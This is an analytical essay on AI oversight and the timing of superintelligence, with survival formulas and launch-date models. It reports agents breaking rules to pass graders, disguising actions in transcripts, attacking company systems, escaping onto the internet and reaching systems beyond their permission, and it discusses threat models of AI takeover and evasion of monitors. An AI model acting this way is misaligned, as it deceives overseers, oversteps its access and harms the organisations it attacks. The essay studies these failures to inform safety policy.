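The method works only while models keep writing down what they are doing. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, so OpenAI's main remedy may be least effective on the model that most needs it. Records of what agents did are a second source of evidence, but agents may learn to falsify those too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately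 see. The two statements may refer to different records, and anyone relying on transcripts to oversee AGI would want to know whether they do.

Anthropic draws a more reassuring lesson from its own incidents, which it considers closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and thinks better-secured tests would have prevented the damage. This is mostly convincing for the model that stopped. It is less so for Opus 4.7, which knew it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking them, since weak security would not excuse a person who did the same.

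Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements letting four independent groups examine its models and safeguards. Six people from one group, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing claims, including whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert oversight. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of groups but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence for them.

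### Two readings of the record

People who fear a long interval can point out that failures grow with both the number of AI systems and their skill. In OpenAI's training runs, agents cheated more often as training went on, and more often tried to explore systems they weren't supposed to access. The training sometimes rewarded this behaviour, because an agent that broke the rules could finish a task that one that followed them couldn't. Agents also did things together that none could have done alone, so testing them one at a time may miss the danger.

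Growth in the number of AI agents could cancel out the benefit of a good safeguard. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that it gives to customers. But if the number of agents grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, in line with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for the computing power that runs AI, the number of attacks would return to its original level about five years after a hundredfold reduction, even if the agents became no more skilful. To keep the number of attacks level for ten years, developers would have to make each agent about 9,500 times less likely to attack.

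People who favour a long interval can reply that oversight exists to catch failures, and in these cases it eventually did. People shut the agents down and told the victims, and no deaths have been reported. The worst failures happened in tests with safeguards deliberately switched off. Companies then searched their records, extended their monitoring and paused some of their work. If people learn from small failures in this way, it is better for those failures to happen with AGI than with superintelligence.

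A shorter interval would also not make oversight easier. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, asks, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Somebody who thinks people can't supervise the agents of 2026 has little reason to hurry towards systems that are much better at evading supervision, unless they expect superintelligence to be so well aligned that it won't need supervising. The summer's incidents hardly support such confidence in current training methods.

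The fact that known failures were caught is limited evidence that oversight has held, because only failures that somebody caught can appear on a public list. The late discoveries suggest that there were quite a few others. The process of learning from failures also looks shaky, since OpenAI closed one route in early July and agents found another within days.

On balance, the record counts heavily against a long interval in which companies keep building more capable agents and running more of them, because overseers would always be learning from older models than the ones they oversee. It counts much less against an interval in which capability stays roughly level, since people could keep fixing faults without the agents getting better at finding new ones. There is no direct evidence on this second case yet, because capability has not stayed level long enough to show how much overseers would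 improve.

### Why ten runs in 122 is not a yearly hazard

AISI counted unsanctioned actions, which agents took in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. That rate should not be used as the chance of disaster in the survival formula. If each run carried an 8.2% chance of disaster, fifty runs would almost certainly produce one, but AISI's 122 runs produced none.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. Some of that gap arises because AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI also gave its agents internet access and sometimes set them faulty tasks that appeared to have no permitted solution. AISI's total also depended on its mix of models, since agents overstepped in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,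 and none of the 44 with other models.

If the runs were independent, the usual margin of error for ten cases would put the true rate between about 4.5% and 14%. The real uncertainty is wider, even for the same models on the same task, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

To get from such a rate to a yearly existential hazard, one has to multiply four quantities:

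hazard ≈ *N* × *a* × *u* × *x*

Here *N* is the number of comparable runs in a year, *a* is the chance that an agent oversteps in a run, *u* is the chance that nobody stops it in time, and *x* is the chance that an unstopped failure becomes an existential catastrophe. The formula is accurate only when the result is small. Suppose *N* is a million, *a* is 8% and *u* is 10%, which gives 8,000 unstopped failures a year. If *x* is one in a billion, the yearly hazard is 0.0008%, which is too small to matter for any plausible wait. If *x* is one in a million, the yearly hazard is 0.8%, and a decade of waiting would add nearly eight percentage points of risk.

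AISI's exercise gives an estimate of *a* for one unusual setting, but no incident so far gives an estimate of *x*. Counting more small failures doesn't solve this, because a year without an existential catastrophe rules out only a yearly probability of one above 95%, by the usual statistical standard, however many smaller incidents occurred. *x* is also unlikely to stay the same, since an agent that could copy itself to computers beyond anyone's reach would be far more dangerous than one trying to fool a scorer.

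### What data would help

Exposure would be the easiest thing to measure. Companies could report how many hours their agents work each month, broken down by whether the agents can reach the internet, other agents, or the company's own training systems. Readers could then meaningfully compare 80 incidents at one company with 20 at another. Without that information, a company can reduce its incidents by running fewer agents, or appear to reduce them by looking less carefully.

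A severity scale should measure loss of control as well as damage. A useful incident report would record how many barriers the agent had passed, how many remained, and whether people could still have shut it down. We may learn more about *x* from an agent that steals nothing but gains control of the monitoring system than from one that causes an expensive outage. Investigators could also ask what a more skilful agent would have done from the same position, although answering would require a good deal of judgement.

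Records of detection delay should include failures that nobody caught at the time. Two teams can estimate how many remain hidden by searching the same transcripts separately. If one team finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's incidents. If it also found about half of all incidents, the total is probably about 60. The teams found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams use the same AI model to read the transcripts, as they might well do given the volume, they will both miss the incidents it misses and underestimate the total. Companies can test for this by planting violations and counting how many each team finds.

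The best evidence on whether a long period of human control gets safer with time would be how long each fix holds before agents escape again. After OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service on 6 July, agents were back on the internet in about two days. After it contained the July attack, the next escape that California describes as following OpenAI's security improvements came two months later. OpenAI had paused or restricted much of its work in between, so its agents had fewer chances to escape. Measured in agent-hours, the gap might have grown a great deal or hardly at all. If that gap kept growing from one fix to the next, even as the agents became more capable, people would have good reason to expect oversight to last for years, but if it shrank, each extra year of control would be more dangerous than the one before.

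## Would superintelligence end the danger?

If AGI gets harder to oversee every year, people may want to reach superintelligence quickly. But hurrying helps only if superintelligence removes the dangers that people create with AGI.

### Power, will and stability

A superintelligence would first need the power to prevent catastrophes, which intelligence alone doesn't provide. To stop a secret laboratory from releasing a virus, it would have to find the laboratory and have a way to close it, such as police or drones. A superintelligence that only answered scientists' questions could design a vaccine, but it couldn't keep two governments from going to war. To prevent more disasters, it would have to watch people more and command more force, which would also let it do more harm if its aims were bad.

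A superintelligence would also have to be willing to use its power this way, which depends on who or what sets its aims. A ruler who controlled it, for example, could order it to win a war rather than prevent one.

The protection would then have to last. A new ruler, a rival system or a change in the AI's own aims could end it, and even a small yearly chance of that would add up over a century.

Some of the danger would remain if a superintelligence were not powerful enough to end it, did not use its power well, or later stopped doing so. Suppose humanity survives the launch, and the new system has a 90% chance of being powerful enough. If it is, it has a 70% chance of using its power well, and if it does that, an 80% chance of continuing to. The chance that the danger ends is then about 50%.

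Peace alone isn't a good enough test, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be peaceful too.

### One superintelligence that obeys a few people

If a government or company launched an obedient superintelligence and used it to disarm everyone else, war between states would end, although disarming a nuclear power might itself take a war. Terrorists would find it very hard to make a virus undetected. One owner would have won the contest between AGI owners that Herd describes.

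The winners would still be human, though, and could quarrel over who gives the orders. Each new leader would inherit more power than any past dictator had, and people outside the group could do little about it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, warns that a large enough strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances irrelevant.

*All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher on the blog Windows on Theory, doubts that a decent group could take control briefly and then give it back, since violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. It credits America's survival to checks and balances, not to saintly presidents.

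A small group might be unable to command a superintelligence at all. Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that nobody should build one. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast, so the staff do about five months' work for each day the boss works. He compares commanding a superintelligence to a fern "controlling" General Motors because company rules require General Motors to do what the fern wants. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which, roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has ways to vary.

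The fern comparison probably goes too far. A taxi passenger doesn't need to understand the engine, because the driver is willing to go where the passenger asks. Somebody could likewise direct a superintelligence that reliably wanted to do what they meant. Ashby's law is a better reason to think that people couldn't force an unwilling superintelligence to obey. Even this outcome therefore depends heavily on the AI's aims.

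### Several superintelligences that obey rival owners

If several owners launched obedient superintelligences at about the same time, war, misuse and coups would remain possible. Aguirre sees four ways for an AI race to end: the racers stop, by agreement or because they are forced to; one wins and stops the others; they destroy each other's ability to race; or several reach superintelligence together. In the last case, he expects the owners either to lose control or to become hostile powers with extraordinary weapons, which he thinks would probably lead to war.

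Windows on Theory takes nearly the opposite view of concentration, and argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. Rival superintelligences would make it harder for one person to rule the world, but they would do less to prevent mass destruction. Checks and balances work when one institution can block another, whereas the owner of one superintelligence could release a virus before anyone could stop it.

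The owners might agree on limits and let machines enforce them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a future in which countries coordinate, use hardware to verify their agreements, and decide democratically what values superintelligent AI should have. He gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of achieving it. He thinks the choice of values matters so much because a handful of these systems would control the robot armies and the information people see. If no owner could override the machines enforcing such an agreement, the owners would already have handed over some of their control.

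### One superintelligence that acts on its own values

After a full handover, no president or general could order the AI to start a war, and ambitious people would no longer have the means to threaten civilisation. But people would also have given up their influence over the future, and if the AI's values were wrong, nobody could correct them.

The table assumes that the owners keep control in the first two outcomes and that, in the third, people have handed authority to an AI that values human lives.

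| Danger | One obeys a few people | Several obey rival owners | One acts on its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to many owners | Ends if the rulers stop everyone else | Remains | Ends if the AI stops everyone else |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Mostly ends, except by the rulers | Remains, with better weapons and better defences | Ends |
| War between states | Ends, possibly after a last war | Remains, and may move faster | Ends |
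| Seizure of power | Remains, with more power to seize | Remains inside each country or company | Ends among humans, since the AI holds the power |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Remains for nearly everyone | Remains | Becomes complete |
| New danger | Permanent tyranny | An arms race between superintelligences | A permanent mistake in the AI's values |

Superintelligence removes the dangers of human conflict and ambition only if humans hand control to it. Anyone who wants a short interval between AGI and superintelligence because people are dangerous therefore has a reason to prefer a handover over a superintelligence that obeys humans, though many who want to hurry probably imagine staying in charge.

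### The case for an early handover

Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google X (Fortune, 2025), advocates handing control to AI. In an August 2025 podcast, transcribed as The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he said that a full handover would be "our salvation". He expects humans to cause more trouble in control than AI would. His view has changed little since. Infobae's *Un ex directivo de Google advirtió sobre la concentración de poder* (2026) quotes him saying that he worries about what humans may order AI to do, not about AI itself.

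Gawdat explains his reasons more fully in Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*. He thinks companies and countries will keep racing because whoever falls behind loses their position. Once one army lets AI control its missiles, opposing generals will be too slow to respond, so they will have to give AI control too. He predicts that a general will eventually order his AI to kill a million people, and that it will refuse because it could settle the dispute in a microsecond by talking to the enemy's AI. Gawdat believes that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition, because the role of intelligence is to bring order to chaos, the most intelligent do so efficiently, and killing people is wasteful.

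That last step doesn't follow, because something is wasteful only relative to a goal. If an AI wanted land for solar panels, clearing away the people who lived there might be efficient. Gawdat also says in the same interview that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people who applied it to evil could destroy everyone. He partly reconciles the two claims by suggesting that intelligence does harm only at a middling level, where people are clever enough to lead a country but not clever enough to talk to their enemies. He offers little evidence that this applies to AI.

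Gawdat's view is also less relevant to existential risk than it seems. He predicts 12 to 15 years of "dystopia" under human-controlled AI, with a great deal of pain, but does not expect it to be the existential disaster that others fear. He also admits that nobody knows the future. Aguirre describes people losing control in much the same way, with commanders and chief executives deferring to AI until they do little more than click "yes, go ahead". He considers this a disaster, whereas Gawdat trusts whatever would take over.

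A more careful version of the case relies on an AI successor that people have good reason to trust. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the first of the reply's two stories, developers train AI agents about as capable as humans to follow instructions. The agents turn out to be as trustworthy as the most trustworthy people alive, even when they could do whatever they like. People then ask them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The agents build a slightly more capable successor that they can trust, and that successor builds another, so no system ever has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

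In the essay's scenario, 10,000 copies of excellent researchers each run at ten times human speed. In one month, they would do more than 8,000 years of research, which would take the 300 or so technical safety researchers of 2023 nearly 28 years. But each copy would have only ten months of thinking time, which could be a problem if the important ideas have to come one after another. The essay acknowledges that this might matter and suggests that the agents could arrange a short pause.

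Trust is the harder part. The essay proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would leave democratic institutions in power even when it could rule the world absolutely. Most humans would fail, including a seemingly kind college friend of the essay's author. The friend said that if he could, he would kill everyone and replace them with a computing "soup" that experienced maximum pleasure.

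The essay offers some evidence that AI might pass. Models that learn to follow instructions in one setting often follow them in others, such as a different language, and Claude answers unusual ethical questions much as a trustworthy person would. This is encouraging, but answering questions about ethics is very different from having absolute power.

In the other story, only later agents need to pass the god emperor test. People train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert a year, then ask them to build an agent that people can trust with two-year tasks. A weaker agent can supervise a stronger one if it has information the stronger one lacks, such as the outcomes of historical events that the stronger one is learning to forecast. Several weaker agents could also share the work of checking one stronger agent. After many rounds of this, the newest agents might pass the test.

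Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI capable of solving the problem would be too intelligent to trust, while an AI only as capable as humans wouldn't solve it. The essay replies that thousands of agents that can do one-year tasks might be enough, so nobody needs a single genius. One commenter objects that developers don't yet know how to make those agents trustworthy. Another points out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour.

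Aguirre objects to the idea of a chain of successors. He imagines a first-grader who looks after a fern because its fronds are pleasant. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step seems to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns.

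A chain of AI systems could be more reliable than that if each one tested its successor and rejected it if it failed. The tests would help less if every successor was good at appearing trustworthy. The story about one-year agents is therefore a better argument for letting AI do safety research while people can still stop it than for handing over power early.

The essay's title also sounds more confident than its conclusion that the arguments for alarm are compatible with anything from a 10% to a 90% chance of AI takeover. If human control carried a 2% risk each year, five years of it would carry a total risk of about 10%, the bottom of that range. Someone could accept the essay's argument and still want several years of preparation.

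### Would a human or an AI be the worse ruler?

Even if AI takeover is fairly likely, a human takeover might be worse. In what he calls a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) asks whether a person or an AI would make better use of the world after seizing it. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

Davidson points out that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can try to reward an AI only for good behaviour and can monitor its actions and even its thinking. Someone who would seize control of the world is also likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless. People sometimes torture out of sadism or revenge. An AI seems less likely to do this, even if it has strange values. A human ruler might also make enormous mistakes when dealing with threats or new technologies, but could avoid many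 of them by taking AI advice.

There are also good arguments that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. Most people care about happiness, friendship and games, but nobody knows what a future AI will care about. An AI takeover would show that attempts to make the AI safe had failed, perhaps completely. A human ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Davidson also expects future AI to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with a smaller share of its training devoted to being helpful, harmless and honest.

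If AI values are more uncertain than human values, an AI that seizes power could have worse values than a human who does, even if AI is better on average. Suppose we score values out of 100, and the scores follow a bell curve for each group. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average about 14 and the humans about 26.

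Davidson argues that an AI with fairly good long-term goals might still seize power if it lacked respect for laws and people's freedom. He also doubts that AI would have completely alien goals, since human concepts probably reflect real patterns in the world that AI would learn too.

But a commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already compared the two and concluded that a human takeover is probably better in expectation.

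Evidence since Davidson wrote has, if anything, made his conclusion harder to defend. He relied partly on how kind and honest AI models seemed in early 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were not obviously trying to hurt anyone, but they broke rules to get a passing score, which is close to what he feared automated rewards would lead to.

His comparison also doesn't settle whether to hurry, because that depends on how likely each takeover is. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 80% of the future's value, and an AI takeover 60%. If hurrying cuts the chance of a human takeover from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 20%, it increases the expected loss from 14% to 16% of the future's value, even though a human takeover would do more damage.

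A deliberate handover differs from both kinds of takeover. An AI that people chose to put in charge hasn't shown that it would seize power, so there is less reason to assume it is dangerous. But it might have fooled people into choosing it.

### Why a handover could be fatal

MIRI thinks it makes very little difference who builds superintelligence. Its essay *The Problem* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, including the people who expected to control it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

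Advanced AI is useful, the argument goes, because it can finish long and difficult tasks, which requires it to keep pursuing a goal and find ways around obstacles. MIRI argues that developers can train how an AI behaves but can't reliably choose its goals or check what they are. Evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, but they ended up liking sweet and fatty food, and then invented junk food. Similarly, a superintelligence could end up with goals that merely coincided with good behaviour during training.

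Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. People use land and energy that a superintelligence could use, and they might switch it off or build a rival. It might therefore kill them deliberately, or make the Earth uninhabitable with the waste heat from its construction projects. MIRI compares this to how builders treat crabgrass on a construction site. It also thinks people would lose any fight, because a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would do about two hundred years of thinking each week.

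Economists might reply that even a far more capable AI would gain from trading with people, who could do the work where their disadvantage was smallest. MIRI answers that trade doesn't protect the weaker side when the stronger one gains more by taking its resources, just as people didn't keep trading with horses after they invented the car.

*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even an AI with the wrong goals is quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe out humanity, and would more probably cooperate with people or avoid them. The argument seems most plausible while each side can still hurt the other, so it applies better to early AGI than to a superintelligence with nothing to fear from us.

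MIRI's figure is far from a consensus. Its essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, although he has also said he personally puts the existential threat above 50%. MIRI's argument is strongest as a warning that nobody knows how to choose an AI's goals. Near-certain extinction follows only if those goals turn out badly enough, which Davidson and others dispute.

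If MIRI is right, the argument for hurrying fails by a wide margin. Even at a yearly hazard of 2%, the accumulated risk would take about 114 years of human control to reach 90%.

A handover could also go permanently wrong without killing anyone. People in 1800 who built a ruler that perfectly shared their values might have made slavery permanent. An AI that kept learning might avoid that mistake, but only if its designers had given it good ways to revise its values. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* argues that even superintelligent agents that did what people intended would probably cause a kind of existential catastrophe, because human autonomy is an important part of a good future. Windows on Theory likewise compares an AI that decides how to reward people to a parent looking after children. Some people might happily give up autonomy in return for safety, but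 later generations couldn't undo the choice if they disagreed.

Designers could try to make the handover reversible by building an AI that gave power back when people asked, but people would be relying on its willingness to do so, which they couldn't test with certainty until it had the power to refuse. By then, they might also have forgotten how to run the world without it.

### Stopping short of superintelligence

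Aguirre would rather keep people in charge than build superintelligence. He would also stop before full AGI, which he describes as a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes "Tool AI" instead. The safest tools have only one of the three properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but not general, for example, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more care.

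Several tools working together under human supervision could do things that none of them could do alone. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions. He wants any autonomous part to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Programmers can already prove mathematically that some short programs have certain properties. Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove much more, for example that a person can always shut down a complex system.

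He thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Doctors and scientists would have powerful tools, although cures for some diseases would arrive later, which he counts as a real loss. If superintelligence offers something that tools can't, people can wait until they can build it safely. Bostrom would object that many people now alive would die during the wait.

This course would still need something to stop the yearly hazard from accumulating. Aguirre thinks Tool AI is "probably manageable" if people have the will and cooperate, but says they could fail. He was judging systems comparable to the best of early 2025, and AI companies have gone well beyond those. A limit set at the models of late 2026 would leave people with much more dangerous tools than he had in mind.

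Different dangers need different remedies. Limits on releasing powerful models would make it harder for terrorists to use them, and better software could protect power stations and weapons from attack. A treaty could make states less afraid that a rival was about to launch a superintelligence. Without AGI, companies would replace fewer workers outright, so people would keep more of their influence. Aguirre still expects many job losses, however, and suggests a basic income.

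Concentrated power is harder to deal with, because limits on releasing models leave the best ones under the control of a few people or groups. Aguirre acknowledges this conflict and proposes publicly owned AI, shares in AI companies that pay dividends to the public, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. Windows on Theory would probably support looser limits, since it warns about growing restrictions on advanced models and about governments using real threats to justify taking away freedom.

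For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a society would need an average yearly hazard of about 0.01%. Some of the remedies could keep the hazard falling, since secure software goes on protecting people after it is written. Others need constant effort, because each generation would have to keep the treaties in force and stop its own leaders from using AI to rule permanently.

The limits might not last either. Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, thinks humanity should refrain from building human-level AI unless people can show that it is reliably stable and obedient. But he expects the power it offers and arms races to make restraint very hard to sustain. The medicines or weapons that superintelligence might produce would constantly tempt people to build it, and better algorithms could make a secret project cheaper every year.

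Aguirre points to past restraint, including limits on nuclear technologies, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These show that governments sometimes refuse a useful technology, but nuclear weapons still spread to nine countries. His best reason for hope is that governments might see a race to superintelligence as suicidal. He argues that the Cold War arms race eased when the superpowers realised that nuclear winter would make an attack disastrous for the attacker even without retaliation. The comparison works only if leaders believe that superintelligence would escape its builders' control, because leaders who expected it to obey them would have a strong reason to cheat.

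If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody broke the limits and launched a superintelligence, the chance of it happening would be about 10% within a decade and 63% within a century. The launch would probably be secret and hurried, and those would be dangerous conditions in which to test whether MIRI is right. MIRI's proposed ban would face the same problem. Aguirre, however, asks people to hold back "at least for a while", until they can build superintelligence safely, which is much easier to defend than a promise that every future generation would have to keep.

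## How long a wait do the timing models recommend?

A few writers have tried to calculate the best date to launch superintelligence by weighing the danger of each extra year of waiting against the safety it might add. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting several centuries, mostly because they use different numbers and count different things.

### The simplest model

The simplest of these models is in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites among the earlier work on the question. In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time. A good launch ends all existential risk and a bad one ends humanity. The only aim is to maximize the chance of a good outcome.

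Call the yearly hazard *λ*, and let *r*(*t*) be the risk that a launch after *t* years would end in catastrophe. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance of success is

e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

The first factor, the survival formula for a constant hazard, shrinks as the wait grows. The second factor grows as safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Suppose the launch risk starts at *r*₀ and research reduces it at a steady proportional rate *δ*, so that *r*(*t*) = *r*₀ × e^(−*δt*). With *r*₀ at 50% and *δ* at 10% a year, the launch risk falls to about 45% after one year and 18% after ten.

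People should keep waiting as long as a little more time adds more to the chance of success than it takes away. Waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of *δr* a year. It also costs *λ* a year, but only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, so the cost is *λ*(1 − *r*). These are equal when

*r* = *λ* / (*λ* + *δ*),

and that is the time to launch. Solving for the wait gives

*t* = (1/*δ*) × ln(*r*₀(*λ* + *δ*) / *λ*),

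or no wait at all if the launch risk is already low enough.

When the initial launch risk *r*₀ is 50%, *δ* is 10% and the yearly hazard is 0.1%, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 1%. That takes 39 years and gives them a 95% chance of success. If the yearly hazard is 2% instead, they should launch after 11 years, at a risk of 17%, and their chance of success is 67%. The table gives the best wait in years for other values of *δ* and the yearly hazard, with *r*₀ still at 50%.

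| Yearly hazard | *δ* = 1% | *δ* = 5% | *δ* = 10% | *δ* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 170 | 65 | 39 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 41 | 34 | 24 | 8 |
| 2% | 0 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

The bottom row shows that, at a hazard of 2%, the recommended wait is longest when research reduces risk at an intermediate rate. Research that removes only 1% of the risk a year isn't worth waiting for. At 50% a year, research removes most of the risk quickly, so the wait is short.

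Getting the date slightly wrong does little harm. At a hazard of 2% and a *δ* of 10%, launching after 5 years or after 20 gives a chance of success of about 63%, four points below the best possible. Misjudging the hazard does more harm. If people wait 39 years because they believe the hazard is 0.1%, but it is really 2%, their chance of success is 45%, lower than if they had launched on the first day. If they launch after 11 years because they believe the hazard is 2%, but it is really 0.1%, their chance is 82% instead of 95%. Somebody who thinks the two hazards are equally likely should wait about 18 years.

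The best launch date also depends on whose survival counts. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of a rival destroying it would do best to launch once the risk from launching had fallen to 9%. If humanity as a whole faced a yearly hazard of only 0.1%, it should wait until the launch risk had fallen to 1%. A government acting rationally for its own survival can therefore launch decades too early for everyone else.

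### A launch that leaves some danger behind

Binder's model assumes that a good launch ends every danger. It doesn't cover a superintelligence that obeys human owners, which would leave some dangers in place, but the model is easy to extend to that case.

Suppose a yearly hazard *μ* remains after a successful launch, and ask for humanity's chance of lasting until some fixed date *H* years away, later than any launch under consideration. That chance is

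e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)) × e^(−*μ*(*H* − *t*)).

Humanity now faces a yearly risk of at least *μ*, whether it launches early or late. Waiting adds only *λ* − *μ* to that risk, so *λ* − *μ* replaces *λ* in the solution.

With *λ* at 2% and *μ* at 1.5%, the best wait grows from 11 years to nearly 24. If *μ* is at least as large as *λ*, there is no reason to hurry, because each extra year makes the launch safer and adds no danger that a launch would have removed. A high yearly hazard is a reason to hurry only to the extent that superintelligence would lower it. For example, someone who fears a long interval because rival states would have AGI, but who expects those states to launch rival superintelligences that are just as dangerous, cannot cite accumulated risk as a reason to launch early.

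### A hazard that changes

If the hazard never declines, the chance of surviving the wait falls towards zero as the wait gets longer, so launching superintelligence eventually becomes better than waiting another year, however dangerous the launch is.

This stops being true if the yearly hazard of waiting falls as people learn to manage AGI. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% and falls by a fifth each year, while the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by about a tenth each year. There is then no best launch date, because the hazard falls faster than the launch risk and waiting another year always lowers the total risk.

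In the economic growth model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020 and later developed with Trammell, humanity is in a "time of perils", which Bostrom summarises as being advanced enough to build doomsday technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens that period, so growth plays the same role in this model as superintelligence does in Binder's. If AGI alone made people rich enough to protect themselves, the model would support fast growth during the interval before superintelligence but give little reason to end it.

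Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) analyzes how long people should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. By Bostrom's account, the answer is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If more consumption adds little to a rich person's life, it isn't worth much risk of death, and people should switch the AI off fairly soon. They should accept far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, because they are then trading one danger to their lives against another. Jones's risk comes from running the AI year after year, so it resembles the state risk of the interval before superintelligence more than the risk of launching superintelligence.

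### How fast the launch risk falls

A constant *δ* is doubtful too, since safety research may go fastest just after AGI arrives. Binder's rule still works if *δ* changes, with a little care. Suppose the launch risk starts at 30%, and *δ* is 100% in the first year, 30% in the second and third, and 5% after that. The launch risk is then 11% after one year and 6% after three, and doesn't reach 2% until year 26. The best wait is about 3 years at a yearly hazard of 2%, and 26 years at 0.1%.

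In both cases, nearly all the benefit comes early. At a yearly hazard of 2%, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 70% to 87%, and the next two years add only about one point. At 0.1%, the chance is 94% after three years, and another 23 years raise it to 96%. But if the hazard turned out to be 2%, waiting those 23 years would lower the chance from 88% to 59%. Anyone unsure about the hazard therefore has a good reason to launch after a few years, provided that safety research really does slow down this much. Waiting the first year is worthwhile unless the yearly hazard is above about 12%, and hardly anybody believes it is that high.

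McAleese guesses that progress on alignment is linear. He estimates that launching superintelligence in 2022 would have carried an existential risk of about 50%. This is lower than the roughly 90% he thinks possible if nobody had worked on alignment, and higher than Ord's 10% for this century, which allows for a good deal of future safety work. If the risk falls by one percentage point a year, as he assumes, alignment would take 50 years to solve.

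He asks only whether one more year of delay is worthwhile, and doesn't calculate a best date. But if we put his straight line into Binder's model, the best wait is 1/*λ* − 50 years, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 50. That gives the full 50 years if the hazard *λ* is 1% or less, 30 years if it is 1.25%, and no wait if it is 2%. Doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% therefore changes the answer from the longest wait to none, and anyone's uncertainty about the hazard is much larger than a factor of two.

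The risk of launching superintelligence might not keep falling during a delay. McAleese warns that a war could raise it, and so could a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the delay and lets AI advance suddenly when the delay ends. Enhancing human intelligence, on the other hand, might lower the risk faster.

### Counting ordinary deaths

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, adding up the expected remaining years of life of people alive today. He says the companion analysis of the timing that would minimise existential risk may never get done.

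His first calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33%.

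Few people would launch at a risk of 97% if they could wait for a lower one, so Bostrom next lets them choose the date. A year's delay now costs the lives of the 2.5% of people who die during it. Working through his assumptions gives a rule very like Binder's. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *δ*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and the launch still has about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

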